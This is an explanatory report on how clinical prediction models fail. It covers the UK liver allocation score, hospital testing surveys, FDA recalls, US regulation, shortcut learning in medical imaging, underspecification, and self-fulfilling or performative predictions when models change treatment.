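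The score may have done better than these figures suggest, because deaths stayed roughly level while livers became scarcer. Transplants from deceased donors fell from 1,017 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 880 a year after it, partly because of the pandemic, while the number of people joining the list each year stayed about the same. But in a count of deaths in the first year or two, a patient who loses 40 years of life counts the same as one who loses ten. The score can therefore succeed at reducing deaths while falling short on its other aim, gaining more years of life.

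Doctors have been able to work around the score to some extent because it mainly ranks patients for livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Transplant centers still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. In *NLOS*, its response to the official review, PSC Support calls these livers a "lifeline" for some of its patients. Their risk of graft failure is about twice as high.

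### Updating and replacing the score

The score also became outdated. The models introduced in 2018 used data from patients registered between 2006 and 2012. By 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant had found that people with most types of liver disease were surviving longer on the waiting list than before, so the old models probably overestimated the danger of waiting. A working group found that updated scores matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for the others, and the organization went back to analyze more data.

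It finally updated the models in October 2022. Seven months later, it set the effect of already being in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models. Whether a patient is in hospital depends partly on a doctor's decision to admit them, much as an antibiotic order depends on a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. An untested software change in September 2019 had also altered which patients appeared on the matching list, and it stayed in place for eight days.

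A committee has since reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's response to a September 2025 draft describes the committee's main recommendations. The new system should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and it should score need with more than UKELD, including measures of quality of life. Cancer patients would join a single system with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. Patients would be able to appeal, and a calculator would let people work out a score themselves. The charity welcomed these plans but complained that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that the work would move to implementation, but the announcement itself did not change how the score ranks patients.

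### How many hospitals test their models

Two famous cases cannot show how often models fail. Hospital surveys address the question indirectly by measuring how many hospitals have tested their models. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analyzed responses from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias on such data.

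Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run such tests. This is worrying because small hospitals' patients may differ most from those the model was trained on, and most of the hospitals bought their models from the company that supplied their record software. Federal analysts found higher rates in the 2024 survey, in which 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias.

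Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how good the tests were or what they found. A hospital could truthfully report that it had checked a model for bias after comparing the model's accuracy across racial groups, and the cost algorithm would have passed that check.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls provide a more direct count of failures, but they cover a different set of products. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6%), most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial.

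The 6% is not a failure rate for clinical prediction models. A company may recall a scanner because of a software fault unrelated to its AI, and newer devices have had less time to develop problems. A model can also be badly wrong for years without being recalled, as pulse oximeters show. Most importantly, the list contains only products that the FDA regulates as devices, so it omits the first Epic sepsis model, the cost algorithm and nH Predict.

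### US rules on clinical algorithms

Three sets of federal rules bear on these models, and the government has moved to loosen two of them.

The anti-discrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In 2024 the health department extended it to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds must not use such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use those traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the part about decision tools in place.

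The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so a hospital could search diligently for tools that use race and never examine the cost algorithm, which did not use it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The second set of rules requires disclosure. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-record software have had to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive models they supply, including what a model predicts, what data it was trained on and how it performed in outside tests. Hospitals could have learned from such a disclosure at the outset that the first Epic model's label was a billing code. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a larger cut in its software rules. The requirements remain in force unless a final rule removes them.

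FDA policy on decision support depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The agency's 2022 guidance interpreted this exemption narrowly and expected software to offer a list of options. The January 2026 revision is more permissive. For example, it allows some software to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The change makes it easier to sell such tools without FDA review, which leaves more of the testing to hospitals.

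Even a strict reading would not have covered some of the best-known failures. The 2016 law also excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, such as software that determines eligibility for benefits or analyzes past claims to predict future use of care. The second example describes the cost algorithm fairly well.

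## Controlled experiments on misleading cues

Lawsuits, recalls and hospital records can show that a model went wrong, but they rarely isolate the cause. The nine hospitals in the study of the first Epic sepsis model, for example, differed in several ways. In a controlled test, researchers change one thing and hold the others fixed.

Many controlled experiments look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no stable link to the disease. Medical images suit this work because researchers can edit them or choose which ones go into a training set. Most of the models below were research models never used to guide care, so the results show what training can produce but don't measure effects on patients.

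### Recognizing the hospital instead of the pneumonia

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but in only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's, probably because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and its X-rays were labeled as pneumonia more readily. The table gives AUROCs on X-rays not used in training.

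| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within either hospital it did about as well as a model trained there alone. The higher pooled score came from comparing patients at different hospitals. The published figures imply that Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set and 20% of the non-cases. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, with ties counted as half, therefore gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2, or 0.86, without any information about the lungs.

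The team trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians use to mark left or right helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use the scanner as a cue for pneumonia.

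To test whether the pneumonia models used a patient's hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
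| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the training hospitals, information about the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The further apart the rates were, the better the model appeared in internal tests. It is less certain that its performance in Indiana fell, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana figures overlap.

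### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and some took all their positive images from one collection and all their negatives from another. A model can then score perfectly by telling the collections apart. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek, Su-In Lee and colleagues recreated this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their models did well on held-back images from the original data, but accuracy fell by half on images from other sources, according to an announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

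The team looked for the cues with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the score. The maps often highlighted text markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The team then trained models on a dataset from a single region, which should have contained fewer such differences, but those models also lost accuracy on images from elsewhere.

Common corrections for shortcuts cannot fix data like the two-collection set. If no COVID-free X-ray comes from the first collection, nothing in the training data separates "has COVID-19" from "comes from this collection". DeGrave thought clinical use of the detectors was rare or nonexistent, but at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

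### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can be fatal if untreated, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist looked through the errors of a research model on the NIH's X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then recorded which test images contained a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

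External validation might not reveal this problem. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a common medical practice can still perform well at other hospitals, because those hospitals use drains too. The model would fail in an emergency department, where patients have not been treated yet. The drain reflects a doctor's earlier decision, much as antibiotic orders did in the first Epic sepsis model.

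Doctors may put drains into larger collapses that are easier to see, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the model used the drain. Kina and Petersen (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They built training sets in which 75% of collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of other images did not. A standard network then had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that fitted this pattern and 0.23 on images that reversed it. If the collapses were only hard to see, the AUROC would fall toward 0.5. A value of 0.23 means the network usually ranked patients with a drain but no collapse above patients with an untreated collapse.

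A model can also fail on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which barely affected the average because they made up only 6% of the total.

### Underspecification

In the drain experiment, using the drain made predictions more accurate on the training data. In other cases, the training data don't determine which cue a model will use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently on other data.

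An invented model with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose that at one hospital a lung shadow s and a text marker m always appear together, in every patient with the disease and in nobody else. The model calculates

score = w₁ × s + w₂ × m,

and should give 1 to patients with the disease and 0 to the rest. Any two weights that add up to 1 do this perfectly. Training starts from random weights and, because s and m are always equal, changes both by the same amount at every step. Starting weights of 0.6 and −0.2 therefore end at 0.9 and 0.1, while starting weights of −0.2 and 0.6 end at 0.1 and 0.9. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, a patient with the disease scores 0.9 on one model and 0.1 on the other.

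Both models get every image right on an ordinary test set, because it is a random sample of the same hospital's images and the shadow and the marker appear together there too. More images from that hospital would not help the developer distinguish the models. The developer needs to test them on images that contain only one of the two cues, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test.

The team found the same effect in real networks by changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, each with a different seed for the final stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera is unlikely to explain the difference (P = 0.007). Two copies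 had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but not on the unfamiliar one.

The kidney experiment used the records of 703,782 US veterans and 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury. All 15 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The team then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell, and by different amounts for different versions. The changes also reversed some decisions, and in two versions that differed only in their random seed, these reversals mostly involved different patients or different times. A version trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so the model had not needed the time of day to perform well on it.

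Choosing the version with the best test score is therefore a weak safeguard. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 genetic models of eye pressure by swapping closely correlated genetic variants. A model's accuracy in British people, on whom the team had trained it, had a correlation of only 0.14 with its accuracy in people of other backgrounds. The result of a stress test also applies only to the copy tested, so a developer who retrains a model has to repeat the test. The COVID-19 researchers allowed for such variation by auditing hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

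### Newer imaging and foundation models

Those early experiments mostly used networks trained for one task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and add a small classifier for a particular disease. Kina and Petersen repeated their drain experiment with two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. The AUROCs were about 0.90 on images that fitted the training pattern, and 0.57 and 0.64 on images that reversed it. Those last two scores are much better than the earlier 0.23, but the models still relied on the shortcut.

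Foundation models for pathology, which analyze microscope images of tissue, have a similar weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models it tested strongly encoded which medical center the tissue came from. Biological features outweighed center-specific ones in only one model, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a comparison of 20 models that found none was fully robust, although models with more training data tended to do better. Standardizing the stain colors and correcting the networks' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centers.

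Information about the center does no harm if predictions don't depend on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing this by changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content fixed. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* trained three types of network to distinguish two lung cancers, using slides of only one cancer from a given center. Errors on that cancer at that center nearly disappeared, but errors on the other cancer increased. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models dominated by biological features lost less accuracy to shortcuts, though the center's signature still prevailed in some images.

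General-purpose models that read both text and images can also get answers right for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions based on medical cases. GPT-5, since superseded, scored 80.9 with the images and 67.6 without them. Some of the answers given without images may have been sound inferences from the patient's history, but the first score still overstates how much the model got from the images. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases chosen for features that mislead, and found that the systems gave more weight to a misleading history than to correct imaging. Cases chosen this way are useful as a stress test, but they don't reliably indicate how often such errors occur in practice.

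### Attempted fixes

Training on data from several hospitals helps only if the model does not learn to use the hospital as a cue. Zech's pooled model did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model (AUC 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725), though with so few cases the improvement could be due to chance. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's X-rays can reduce accuracy for the worst-served group of patients, and that balancing the two datasets sometimes made performance worse.

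Subgroup testing would have exposed the drain problem only if someone had recorded the drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such information is often incomplete, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on qualities of the image signal that clinical logs don't record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering images that the network represented in similar ways. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error cluster. The method did not usefully separate subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

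Another test is to hide parts of each image and check whether the model stays accurate. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but AUROCs showed no sign of them in glaucoma detection. Developers can also edit one feature at a time. *RadEdit* (2023) removes a collapsed lung from an X-ray but leaves the drain in place, while an earlier editing method removed the drain too.

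Several teams have reduced a model's dependence on a known cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia model to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which improved its accuracy at outside hospitals. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports similar accuracy with and without chest tubes, though the comparison included only 39 collapsed lungs without a tube. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods and got the best results by both rebalancing the training data and separating disease information from cue information inside the network.

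Kina and Petersen's most successful fix for the standard network recalibrates its scores without changing the network itself. It adjusts the scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both groups. Suppose half the training images show a collapse. The odds of a collapse are then 3:1 with a drain and 1:3 without, so the correction divides the predicted odds by 3 for images with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for images without one. The predicted probability of a collapse might fall from 60% to 33% for a patient with a drain and no collapse, and rise from 40% to 67% for a patient with an untreated collapse. This reverses the order of the two patients, which a single recalibration for all patients could not do.

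This raised the standard network's AUROC on the reversed images from 0.23 to 0.73, which shows that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs as well as drains. The method requires knowing whether each new image contains a drain, and the test set had only 100 images. The AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images that fitted the usual pattern. A hospital comparing the two versions on ordinary test data, where most collapsed lungs have drains, could easily pick the one that misses untreated patients.

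## Mathematical analysis of predictions that change treatment

A chest drain in an X-ray shows that a doctor has already treated the patient. Treatment also changes the outcomes that models are trained to predict, which is harder to spot. If treatment saved most patients of a certain kind, a model trained on their records may give similar patients a low risk, and someone may decide that these patients don't need the treatment that saved the earlier ones. Most of the work on this problem consists of proofs and simulations, which show what can go wrong and under which conditions, but not how often it happens.

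### Risk and benefit

Let r₁(x) be the risk of death with treatment for patients with inputs x, and r₀(x) their risk without it. Let π(x) be the share of these patients whom doctors treated in the past. Three different quantities can then matter:

Risk under past treatment = π(x) × r₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) × r₀(x)

Risk without treatment = r₀(x)

Benefit of treatment = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

The first formula assumes that, among patients with the same x, doctors did not favor the sicker or healthier ones for treatment. A model trained on hospital records learns the risk under past treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to treat usually needs to know how much the treatment would help.

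The table gives invented figures for three kinds of patient with pneumonia. Treatment here means intensive care.

| | Treated in the past | Risk with treatment | Risk without treatment | Risk under past treatment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 6% | 30% | 7% | 24 points |
| Typical older patient | 20% | 9% | 12% | 11% | 3 points |
| Late-stage cancer | 50% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 2 points |

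A perfectly accurate model of past outcomes would rank the asthma patient as the safest of the three. If the one free intensive care bed went to the patient with the highest predicted risk, the cancer patient would get it, whether the model perfectly predicted past outcomes or risk without treatment. The asthma patient would gain twelve times as much from the bed as the cancer patient would. The care program that used the cost algorithm made a similar assumption when it used need as a proxy for benefit.

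In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue that a model meant to warn of danger should predict a patient's risk without treatment. Otherwise it will class some high-risk patients as low-risk, because doctors have successfully treated patients like them. From that baseline, developers can compare the patient's risk under different treatments.

### Asthma and pneumonia

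In the best-known example, a US project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home (Cooper and colleagues, 1997). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

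The project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk of dying. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that kept their risk low.

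The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it in their weights. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as dropping asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They still did not use the networks, because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see and change its asthma weight.

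Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. Their model adds up a separate risk score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and displays each score as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). The asthma pattern reappeared in its graphs, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The original project had not noticed these two other patterns. The team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

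A test on held-out records could not have exposed the error, because asthma patients in those records also survived more often. Correcting the model would probably make it look slightly less accurate on such a test. The pattern is an error only for some uses. Caruana (2022) noted in a later talk that the unedited model suits a health insurer forecasting outcomes under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

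Setting the asthma score to zero only partly repairs the model. It stops asthma from dangerously lowering a patient's predicted risk, but it does not supply the risk that patient would face at home. An expert has to guess that, because few asthma patients in the data went without intensive care. Dropping asthma and retraining could also fail, because Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs can change when developers remove a correlated input. Wheezing, another of the original model's 46 inputs, might then lower the predicted risk for some of the same patients.

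The neural networks never guided patient care, so this was a near miss. The problem was discovered because a cruder model trained on the same records happened to be readable.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) study how a model can harm patients and still look accurate. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

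Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 80% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 30% survive with it and 10% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumors | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumors | 30 | 10 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.85 |

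Using the model leads to 20 more deaths within six months, yet its AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.85. When a model gives only two different scores, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. When everyone is treated, 80 of the 110 survivors have the higher score (73%) and 70 of the 90 patients who die have the lower one (78%). When the model's scores determine treatment, the figures are 80 of 90 (89%) and 90 of 110 (82%). All the extra deaths are among patients the model had already scored as likely to die, so its scores match the new outcomes better.

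Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They assume that treatment and the model's input each have two values, such as yes and no, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. If the outcome is good, such as survival, and treatment doesn't make it less likely for patients with either input value, then the AUROC cannot fall after deployment. This holds however high the AUROC was beforehand, so a good external validation offers no protection.

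A rise in AUROC is not always bad news. Only one group's treatment has changed, so a rise means that this group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's. Whether that is good depends on which group it was and what the hospital did before, as the paper sets out:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
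| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals seldom meet these conditions, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the hospital adopted a model, and most models have many inputs. The paper leaves those cases to later work and recommends the table only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation. In its simulations, which used no patient data, some harmful models had rising AUROCs even without unusually large treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

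Doctors do use predictions in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that would probably be futile, though van Amsterdam and colleagues present no evidence that it has harmed anyone. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk of death is high.

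Calibration is more revealing than AUROC here. The radiotherapy model predicted that 30% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and only 10% did. In general, if a hospital changes the share of patients it treats from π(x) to π′(x), then

change in risk = −(π′(x) − π(x)) × benefit of treatment.

The change is zero only if doctors treat these patients as before or the treatment has no effect on them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Such a model could still be useful for other purposes, such as helping doctors tell a family what to expect.

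Poor calibration after deployment does not prove harm either. If fewer patients survive than predicted, the model may have led doctors to withhold useful treatment, or the hospital may have begun to receive sicker patients.

### Models that prevent the outcomes they predict

The opposite problem arises when a warning works. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone. When the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

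Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If staff received no warnings, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would deteriorate. With the warnings, staff treat every flagged patient and prevent three quarters of the deterioration in that group.

| | Scores hidden from staff | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
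| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The alert prevents more than half of all the deterioration on these wards, yet every accuracy measure gets worse. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch the alert off. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in 2019 that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will seem to degrade.

This defense does not fit every model with poor results. It could apply to the Texas study, where doctors were seeing the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it changes how to interpret findings such as the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model, but it does not fit that test, because the Michigan team excluded hospitalizations in which the model could have alerted staff.

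A hospital has to know what staff did after each alert to tell whether the model is succeeding or failing. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. A fall in accuracy may mean the model is working if clinicians nearly always follow them, but if clinicians mostly ignore the alerts, the model cannot have prevented much and some other cause is more likely.

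### What retraining does to such models

Retraining is the standard response to a model that has become less accurate, and it helps with some kinds of drift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which replayed six years of emergency triage, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining is riskier when the model has changed the outcomes.

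In the deterioration example, a retrained model would predict a 10% risk for patients of the flagged type. If the alert threshold is 15%, the alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and 40% of them deteriorate again. The next retraining restores the 40% prediction and the alerts. The hospital could alternate between the two versions indefinitely, leaving these patients without early treatment half the time.

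A self-fulfilling model instead stabilizes with retraining. Retraining the radiotherapy model lowers predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumors from 30% to 10%, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and 10% still survive. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but the recent data no longer contain evidence that radiotherapy helped.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital does not offer ECMO when predicted survival is below 10%. Such patients die without it, and the model retrained on these deaths predicts 0% survival. ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no data showing this.

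Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the effects of acting on predictions and retraining, using 130,000 intensive care admissions. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the admissions came from its own hospitals in New York and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three situations:

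| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model of death risk and then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model and then builds a model of death risk | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second situation shows that using one model can damage another that predicts a different outcome. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also changes who dies. A developer who later trains a mortality model on the resulting records may know nothing about the earlier model. The size of the losses depends on how the simulation represents clinicians' responses, so losses in a real hospital could be larger or smaller.

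### Performative prediction

The general name for these effects is performative prediction, which means that the use of a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a distribution shift that a model's own deployment causes. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of patients and outcomes once that model is in use. If ℓ is the loss, or penalty for an inaccurate prediction, the performative risk is

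PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary training, the data stay the same whichever weights the developer chooses. Here, each choice of weights also produces different data. A model θ* is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model again:

θ* minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The deterioration alert alternates because it violates the last condition. Lowering a prediction from 16% to 14% stops treatment altogether.

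Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest performative risk, and they develop methods for minimizing that risk directly.

In medicine, minimizing performative risk can be the wrong goal. If a fraction p of patients survive and the model correctly predicts p, the average squared error is p × (1 − p). For patients with fast-growing tumors, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with radiotherapy and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without it. A developer who minimized performative risk would therefore withhold radiotherapy, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all patients die. The training objective is misspecified for choosing treatment because it measures prediction error and gives no weight to survival.

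The framework also lacks a comparison with not using the model, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken et al., 2024) points out. The paper defines the effect of deployment by comparing outcomes with and without the model, which is the comparison a hospital needs.

### Remedies and their costs

Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both regard cluster-randomized trials as the best test. Researchers give the model to randomly chosen wards or clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the remaining wards or clinicians. The comparison includes the effects of everything clinicians do in response to the scores, so researchers don't have to model those responses.

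Trials of this kind have to be large. If an alert reduces mortality from 6% to 5%, a trial that randomizes individual patients needs about 8,100 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing whole wards requires more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of just 0.01 between them, each group would need about 24,000. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take years, during which the model may go out of date, and that its results may not apply at other hospitals.

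Developers can also build models that predict the outcome under each treatment, an approach known as prediction under intervention. In principle, such a model estimates r₀(x) and r₁(x) separately, and the difference between them gives the benefit. The best training data come from randomized trials of the treatment. With ordinary medical records, developers have to correct for how doctors chose whom to treat. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them.

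In the asthma example, the estimated risk without intensive care may rest on very few patients. If 95 of 100 asthma patients went to intensive care, each of the other five represents 20 people. With a true risk of 30%, an estimate from five patients has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. More data would reduce this error, but not the bias that arises if doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care for reasons missing from the records. The estimated risk would then be too low, and asthma patients might again look safe to send home. Developers also cannot test the estimated benefit of treatment in the usual way, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

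A held-out group is a less expensive safeguard against bad retraining. The hospital hides the scores of a small random share of patients from staff and retrains the model only on those patients' records. In the deterioration example, hiding the scores for 10% of the 1,000 patients would leave about ten high-risk patients without an alert, and three more of them would deteriorate than if staff had seen the scores. Ten patients give only a rough estimate of the risk. A larger group would improve it, but more patients would suffer preventable harm.

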